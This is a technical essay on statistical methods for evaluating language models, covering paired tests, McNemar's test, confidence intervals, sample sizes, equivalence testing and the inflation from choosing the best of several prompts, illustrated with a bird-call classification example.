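With only four species listed, the bird-call model got 54 of 200 descriptions right without examples and 60 with them. Both runs used the same 200 descriptions, so the tester can compare the results for each description as well as the two totals. The table does this for both lists of species, always going from the run without examples to the run with four:

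| Species listed | Right both times | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 12 | 48 | 12 | 128 |
| Four | 30 | 30 | 24 | 116 |

The gain is the number of questions that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong, which is 36 with ten species and 6 with four. A question the model got right both times adds one to each total, so it cancels out, and a question it got wrong both times adds nothing. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states that pairs on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. Questions with the same result both times matter only when converting the gain to percentage points, since a gain of 6 questions is 3 points out of 200 but 0.3 points out of 2,000.

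### What pairing gains

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. It therefore has to allow for the possibility that one set was easier, which is impossible when the questions are the same. If A and B are the results on one question in the two conditions, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same questions tend to be easy in both conditions, and an unpaired test leaves it out. With four species listed, the standard error of the gain is 4.5 points unpaired and 3.7 points paired. If the two runs were independent, we would expect about 16 questions to be answered correctly in both, but the model answered 30 correctly both times. The model may be able to identify those birds, or it may tend to pick the same species whenever it is given the same description.

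*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts on the same documents, calls an unpaired test both invalid and less powerful. In practice, though, an unpaired test is usually conservative, because the covariance between the two conditions' scores is rarely negative.

A paired test needs the result for every question, but many papers publish only totals. For this reason, Chandrahas (2026) had to use unpaired tests in *evalci* to reanalyse the MMLU scores of nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.8 points apart on 14,042 questions, which was not significant after a correction for 36 comparisons. The unpaired standard error of that gap is 0.37 points. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the questions, the paired standard error would be 0.27 points, and the gap would be three standard errors instead of about two.

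### McNemar's test

Let G be the number of questions that turned right and L the number that turned wrong. If the examples made no difference to accuracy, each of these G + L questions would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the real one:

p = 2 × Σ C(G + L, k) / 2^(G + L), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of G and L

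*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example small enough to work by hand. Out of 20 problems, a new method solves 8 that the old one got wrong and fails 1 that the old one got right. If each of these 9 differences were a fair coin toss, there would be 512 equally likely outcomes, 10 of which have at most one loss. Doubling that probability for a two-sided test gives p = 2 × 10/512, or 0.039. When gains and losses are equal, p is 1.

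When one run listed ten species and the other listed four, 48 bird-call questions went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong (p ≈ 0.000003). Chance is very unlikely to explain that change, but the shorter species list could, so only the comparison with four species listed in both runs can test for learning. In that comparison, 30 questions went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong (p = 0.50), so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

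Statisticians disagree about whether to use the exact version. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences that a less cautious test would find. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split that occurred. Its rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit. For the bird calls with four species, mid-p is 0.42 instead of 0.50, which leads to the same conclusion. In one of their medical examples, with a split of 16 to 6, the exact p is 0.053 and the mid-p is 0.035, so only the mid-p is below 0.05. A tester should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

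The test uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. An answer that changes from one wrong species to another counts as wrong both times, so the p-value can be high even when the examples changed the model's answers. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found that moving the same five examples to another part of the prompt changed up to 45.5% of a small Qwen model's answers in a news-classification test.

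### An interval for the gain

A p-value doesn't say how large the gain is. With n questions, the gain is (G − L)/n and its standard error is

SE = √(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

| Species listed | Gain | 95% interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 18 points | 10.8 to 25.2 | 0.000003 |
| Four | 3 points | −4.2 to 10.2 | 0.50 |

So with four species listed, the examples may have lowered the model's score by as much as 4 points or raised it by as much as 10. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that this simple interval contains the true difference less often than it should and can extend past 100%. Adding 1 to G, 1 to L and 2 to n before calculating the interval is an easy improvement. Here it moves the lower limit only to −4.3, but it matters more in small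 tests.

Publishing G and L lets readers check the result. In *IRC-Bench* (2026), models had to recognise what people were describing in their reminiscences. Solved examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35.1% to 41.1%, with 400 questions changing from wrong to right (G) and 120 from right to wrong (L). The scores imply about 4,630 questions, which gives an interval of 5.1 to 7.0 points for the gain. For GPT-4o mini, the counts of 275 and 150 give a gain of 2.7 points, but the published accuracies differ by 3.6. Either the counts or the accuracies must be wrong, but both gains are much larger than chance would explain.

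NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and using a power analysis to choose the number of questions. It does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The second kind needs wider intervals because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. The intervals above are for the second kind, which is nearly always what someone means when they ask whether a model learned to recognise bird calls.

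### Two tests against chance are not a comparison

Testing each condition against guessing doesn't show whether the conditions differ from each other. Suppose the bird-call model had scored 61 with examples instead of 60, just enough to be significantly above guessing among four species. Its score of 54 without examples is not significantly above guessing, since a guesser does at least that well about 28% of the time. A tester might still conclude from these two results that the examples made the difference.

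A claim that examples raised a score needs a test of the difference between the two conditions. Comparing each score with chance is not enough, because scores as close as 60 and 61 can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff for significance. If adding examples changed 31 answers from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, McNemar's test gives p = 0.42, which is no evidence of a difference. Two scores can also differ a lot when both are far above chance.

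### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed depends on the true gain δ and on D, the share of questions on which the two conditions disagree. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − δ²))² / δ²

In the bird-call test with four species, D is 54/200, or 27%. Some results of the formula are:

| Disagreement | True gain | Questions needed |
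|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10 points | 210 |
| 27% | 5 points | 850 |
| 27% | 3 points | 2,350 |
| 10% | 3 points | 870 |

Reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take nearly twelve times as many descriptions as the tester has. With 200, the chance of detecting it is about one in eight. If the two conditions disagree on 54 descriptions, the smallest significant split is 35 to 19, a gain of 8 points, so a significant result would greatly overstate a true gain of 3 points.

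Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar example and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. That example assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference on each question, compared with 0.27 here. A model near chance gives unstable answers, so a test of whether it has learned a little needs more questions than most.

### Asking the same question several times

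Some of the disagreement between two conditions comes from randomness in the model's replies. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest with an unchanged prompt, in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18.

Asking each question several times in each condition and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. The threshold falls to 8 points for a paired test and to 2 to 4 points for a paired test on averaged results.

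A tester can check whether repeats are worthwhile by first running one condition twice. If two identical bird-call runs disagree on 20% of the questions, most of the 27% disagreement between conditions is random, and ten runs per condition would cut the number of questions needed from 2,350 to about 780. That takes more than three times as many calls to the model, but the calls may cost less than new descriptions. Repeats eventually stop helping because they cannot remove the variation between questions. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it because it can change the score and make results differ more from question to question.

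Once the results are averages, McNemar's test no longer applies, because a question can score 0.3 in one condition and 0.6 in the other. The tester instead takes the difference for each question and calculates the standard error of those differences.

The tester shouldn't pool all the replies and count each one as a separate question. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) compares models that judge individual words spoken by people with aphasia, a language disorder. For one pair of models it adds up the disagreements from five runs, gets 144 against 108, and reports p = 0.027. If the five runs had all made the same judgments, there would really be only about 29 disagreements against 22, and p would be close to 0.4. The truth is probably somewhere in between. (The paper doesn't rely on this result, which fails its correction for 15 comparisons.)

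### Questions that belong together

Questions can also be related to one another. Suppose the 200 bird-call descriptions come from 50 recordings, with four descriptions of each. If an example happens to help with one recording, it will probably help with all four descriptions, so the test contains less information than 200 separate questions would. The standard remedy is to resample whole groups:

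1. For each description, subtract the result without examples from the result with them.
2. Draw 50 recordings at random, allowing repeats, and keep all four descriptions of each one drawn.
3. Average the differences.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

When questions come in equal groups of m, grouping multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between differences in the same group. If ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 1.38, and the interval for the 3-point gain would widen to −7 to 13 points. The 18-point gain would still be clearly above zero.

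The effect can be much larger in tests with bigger groups. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six wordings and resampled whole questions, so that 180 prompts counted as 30 independent units.

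### The choice of examples as a source of luck

The bird-call tester picked four examples separately for each description, so lucky and unlucky choices largely average out over the 200 descriptions. Many testers instead put one fixed set of examples in every prompt. All the answers then depend on how good that set happens to be, and adding questions doesn't average this out. McNemar's test can show that this particular set helped, but not that solved examples help in general.

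To support the general claim, the tester needs several independently drawn sets. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) used five draws for every few-shot setting, as Long and colleagues did. Suppose the tester draws five sets for the version of the bird-call test in which all 200 descriptions belong to the same four species, so that one set can serve for every prompt. If the gains were 9, 6, 3, 1 and −4 points, the average would be 3 and the standard deviation 4.9. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.2. With only five sets, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −3 to 9 points.

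That interval accounts for variation between sets of examples, but not for variation between questions beyond these 200 descriptions. To account for both, the tester can resample sets and questions in each round, or use a mixed model. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a regression with questions or groups as random effects gives the same results as Miller's formulas when there are two models. The tester can add the set of examples to such a regression as another random effect.

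### When no difference means no learning

The p-value of 0.50 for the bird calls could occur because the examples had no effect or because the test was too small to detect one, so it doesn't show that the model learned nothing. *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* reports a similar p-value, 0.47, for the difference between no examples and five, and the same two explanations are possible there.

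*Evaluating LLMs on Kazakhstan's mathematics exam for university admission* calls Claude and Llama "statistically equivalent" because a McNemar test found no significant difference, but that result doesn't establish equivalence. The models answered 84 and 83 of 139 questions correctly. Even if they disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 9 percentage points, and few people would call models 9 points apart equivalent.

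An equivalence test checks whether the true difference between two conditions lies within a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, which the tester sets beforehand. The usual method, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), must reject both a difference above the upper limit and a difference below the lower one, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For the bird calls with four species, that interval runs from −3 to 9 points, so the result does not show equivalence with a margin of 5 points. It rules out a gain of much more than 9 points, but a smaller amount of learning is still quite possible.

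In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested whether prompt wording affected eight models' accuracy on 1,037 law-school admission questions, using an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. None showed a significant overall difference among three prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine equivalence checks, but two small models passed none. The small models got only about 60% right, and models with similar accuracy tend to change many answers from run to run. With 1,037 questions, a paired test can establish equivalence within 2 points only if two conditions disagree on fewer than about 15% of them. The lack of a significant difference was therefore strong evidence that prompt wording had little effect on GPT-5's accuracy, but weak evidence of this for the small models.

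Ku also had a separate test of 77 questions, too few for the 2-point margin. One of the small models scored between 53% and 70% on this test depending on the prompt, a significant difference. Its three scores on the 1,037 questions were within 1.5 points of each other.

If examples made no difference to accuracy but the two bird-call conditions still disagreed on 27% of the questions, the tester would need about 930 descriptions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points, and about 5,800 for 2 points. Suppose that with 5,800 descriptions, 790 answers changed from wrong to right and 776 from right to wrong. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy would run from −0.9 to 1.4 points, which is within the 2-point margin, and the tester could fairly say that the examples taught the model almost nothing that this test measures. The tester has to fix the margin before the run,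 because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough to contain the interval.

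## Allowing for the choice of the best prompt

A tester who tries ten sets of examples and reports the best score has had ten chances to be lucky. Suppose the bird-call tester ran the whole test ten times, picking four new examples for every description each time, and the 60 right answers came from the best run. Using new examples for each description evens out their quality within a run, but it doesn't even out lucky guesses. The score to beat is then the best score among ten guessers, which Yauney and Mimno call the maximum random baseline.

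### The best of several guessers

One guesser's number of right answers follows the binomial distribution, with n questions and a probability p of getting each one right. Let F(k) be the probability that this guesser gets at most k right. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all t of them do, so if they guess independently,

P(best ≤ k) = F(k)ᵗ

The probability that the best guesser gets exactly k right is the difference between two such values:

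P(best = k) = F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

Multiplying each k by its probability, adding up and dividing by n gives the expected accuracy of the best guesser:

(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

For example, if two guessers each answer two yes-or-no questions at random, each gets none, one or two right with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both get none right 1/16 of the time, and neither gets more than one right 9/16 of the time. The better score is therefore one 8/16 of the time and two 7/16 of the time. It averages 1.375 out of 2, or 69%, although each guesser alone averages 50%.

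The same reasoning gives the probability that the best guesser gets at least s right:

P(best ≥ s) = 1 − F(s − 1)ᵗ

For ten prompts on a two-option test with 100 questions, Yauney and Mimno put the baseline at 57.5% (the exact sum is 57.7%). With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to raise it that far. For the bird-call test, with 200 questions and a 25% chance of guessing right among four species, the formulas give:

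| Sets of examples tried | Expected score of the best guesser | Chance that it gets 60 or more right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 (25.0%) | 6% |
| 5 | 57.2 (28.6%) | 28% |
| 10 | 59.6 (29.8%) | 48% |
| 50 | 64.1 (32.0%) | 96% |
| 200 | 67.3 (33.7%) | almost 100% |

If the 60 right answers came from the best of ten runs, guessing would produce almost exactly the same result. The tester would then need 67 right answers to rule out guessing under the 5% convention, instead of the 61 needed for a single run.

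### How many published-style results fail the stronger baseline

Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, with 32 to 200 questions each, and put one, two or four examples in the prompt. For each of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, they tried up to 200 random sets of examples and kept the best score. That score beat the ordinary baseline in 255 cases, but in 56 of those (22%) it fell short of the maximum random baseline.

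Four tasks accounted for 44 of the 56 reversals, and eight tasks had none. Identifying languages and judging whether arguments are valid had 12 each, naming films from emoji had 11, and "known unknowns" had 9. Each task had 18 combinations, so on the two worst tasks, two thirds of the results changed from apparent success to something guessing could explain. Without the compression, 16% of the results that beat the ordinary baseline failed the stronger one.

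The models are old and very weak by present standards, so a newer model would probably fail on fewer of these tasks. The baseline depends only on the number of questions, the chance level and the number of prompts, not on the model. It matters most for small tests that are still hard for the model.

The researchers also checked whether beating the stronger baseline predicts above-chance scores on held-out questions. They chose whichever of 200 prompts scored best on three quarters of each task's questions, then scored it on the rest, using 100 random splits. The held-out score was above chance 73% of the time overall, 81% of the time when the first score had beaten the ordinary baseline, and 92% when it had beaten the stronger one.

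The stronger baseline also rejected 21% of the prompts that went on to beat chance, compared with 2% for the ordinary baseline, and its predictions were right slightly less often overall (79% against 82%). Beating chance is easy, however, since random guessing does so about half the time. In the task of judging arguments, the chosen prompts beat chance only 37% of the time, so their best scores were probably mostly luck.

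### Why real prompts are not independent guessers

The formula assumes that the guesses for each prompt are independent. In practice, all the prompts share the same questions, and a model often repeats its answer when the examples change. If ten sets of examples produced identical answers, trying all ten would be the same as trying one, and the baseline would return to 25%.

A rough correction uses the correlation ρ between being right in one run and being right in another:

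expected best ≈ np + κ × √(np(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

κ is the average of the highest of t draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. With four species listed, the bird-call runs with and without examples had a correlation of 0.34. If the ten few-shot runs were equally correlated, the best score from guessing would average about 58 instead of 59.6.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions and compared four new versions at a time with the current one. They found that roughly half of the error variance in each version's measured gain was common to all four.

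The choice of the best prompt also affects comparisons with the model's own baseline. The bird-call model scored 54 in a single run with four species listed and no examples. If the examples had not helped, each of the ten few-shot runs would have had the same expected score as that run. With a correlation of 0.34, the best of the ten would still have beaten the single run by about 8 questions on average, more than the 6 the tester observed.

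Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the same unfairness on a 500-question test with equally good prompts. The best score from 3 prompts overstated the true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the best from 50 overstated it by 4.0. The best of 50 fully independent scores would have overstated it by 4.9. When one system had 50 prompts to choose from and an identical system had 3, the first scored higher 94% of the time.

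Response bias can push the best score above or below the maximum random baseline. Suppose a model takes a yes-or-no test of 100 questions with ten different prompts, and the examples in each prompt determine which single answer it gives to every question. If the key has 50 of each answer, every prompt scores exactly 50%, so the maximum random baseline of 57.7% is too high. If "yes" is correct for 60 questions, at least one of the ten prompts will almost certainly make the model always answer "yes" and score 60% without distinguishing between questions. The tester should therefore check the winning prompt's confusion matrix as well as its score.

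Readers often can't apply the formula because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts. Yauney and Mimno randomly sampled 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference. Six used several prompts, three of those reported the best score, and only one of the three stated how many times it had used the questions.

When a paper doesn't report how many prompts were tried, the reader can work out how many tries it would take for guessing to explain the best score. With 11 independent guessers, the best will get at least 60 out of 200 more often than not. Reaching 80 would take about 300,000 guessers, so the unreported number of prompts would hardly matter for a score that high.

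### Choosing on some questions and scoring on others

The usual alternative is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it once on another. A guesser that did well on the first set has no advantage on the second, so its expected score is 25%, no matter how many prompts the tester tried or how closely related they were. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the separate questions are there to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the score. In machine learning, they usually guard against a model memorising its training data, but here the model's weights don't change, so it has no training data to memorise.

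Dividing the questions makes the result noisier. If the bird-call tester chose among the ten sets on 100 descriptions and scored the winner on the other 100, a single guesser would score at least 30% about 15% of the time. It would be better to score the winner on new descriptions than to divide the old ones. The tester should also run the baseline without examples on the held-out questions to allow a paired comparison, and should use the first 100 descriptions for any choice between zero-shot wordings.

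Hu and Tang measured the gap between selection and held-out scores when a program searches for prompts. They ran GEPA, which rewrites an instruction based on the model's mistakes, with a small Qwen model. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' requests, GEPA compared prompts on 16 questions. The score rose by 18.8 points on those questions and by 1.2 points on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points on all three tests. The formula for independent guessers doesn't fit scores from such a search well, because each new prompt builds on prompts selected earlier.

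Even a small held-out set helps. In Hu and Tang's rewriting loops, which used 16 questions to select instructions, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a tester looking for a gain of 3 points would need many more questions.

*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared about ten instructions on only 30 questions. With four options and 30 questions, the best of ten random guessers averages 37.5%. The program resamples the 30 questions 20 times and picks the instruction that scores highest most often, but resampling can't detect that those questions happened to suit one instruction. The reported scores avoid this problem because they come from 500 other questions. On MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 23.2% with a deliberately bad instruction to 94.5% with the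 chosen one, a far larger gain than choosing among guessers could produce.

The inflation can also be small. In experiments on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Xu and colleagues compared the best prompt's score with a target for how a prompt chosen the same way would score on fresh data, and the average error was only 0.22 points. The best score was 1 to 3 points above their reference value on average, but that reference averages almost evenly over all the candidate prompts, so much of the gap may be the real advantage of a better prompt.

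### Checking a search for the best examples

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for spotting errors such as deformed hands in AI-generated pictures. It describes several ways of choosing the ten solved examples for each prompt. One is to draw several random sets, score each on a validation set and keep the best. The paper doesn't give the number of sets. If it was ten, and every answer was a coin toss, the best set's accuracy would average about 53% on a balanced validation set of 500 pictures, and about 55% on the 200 pictures in the paper's smaller set-up.

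Prompt selection doesn't inflate the published results, because Burgess and colleagues score the system on separate test pictures. Their main results also use a different method, which retrieves the examples most similar to each test picture.

Response bias is a bigger concern. The main measure is F1, which combines recall (the share of faulty pictures that the model finds) with precision (the share of its alarms that are right). About two thirds of the test pictures are faulty, so a program that called every picture faulty would average an F1 of about 0.81 over the five tests, based on the rates the paper lists. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.217 without examples to 0.802 with the full system, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.560 to 0.817.

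Most of that rise could therefore come from making the models more likely to answer "faulty". They also got better at telling faulty pictures from the others, since about 76% of their "faulty" answers were right, compared with 68% for a program that always answers "faulty". But a search that keeps the prompt with the highest F1 will favour prompts that produce more "faulty" answers, and the same bias will raise F1 on held-out pictures with the same share of faults.
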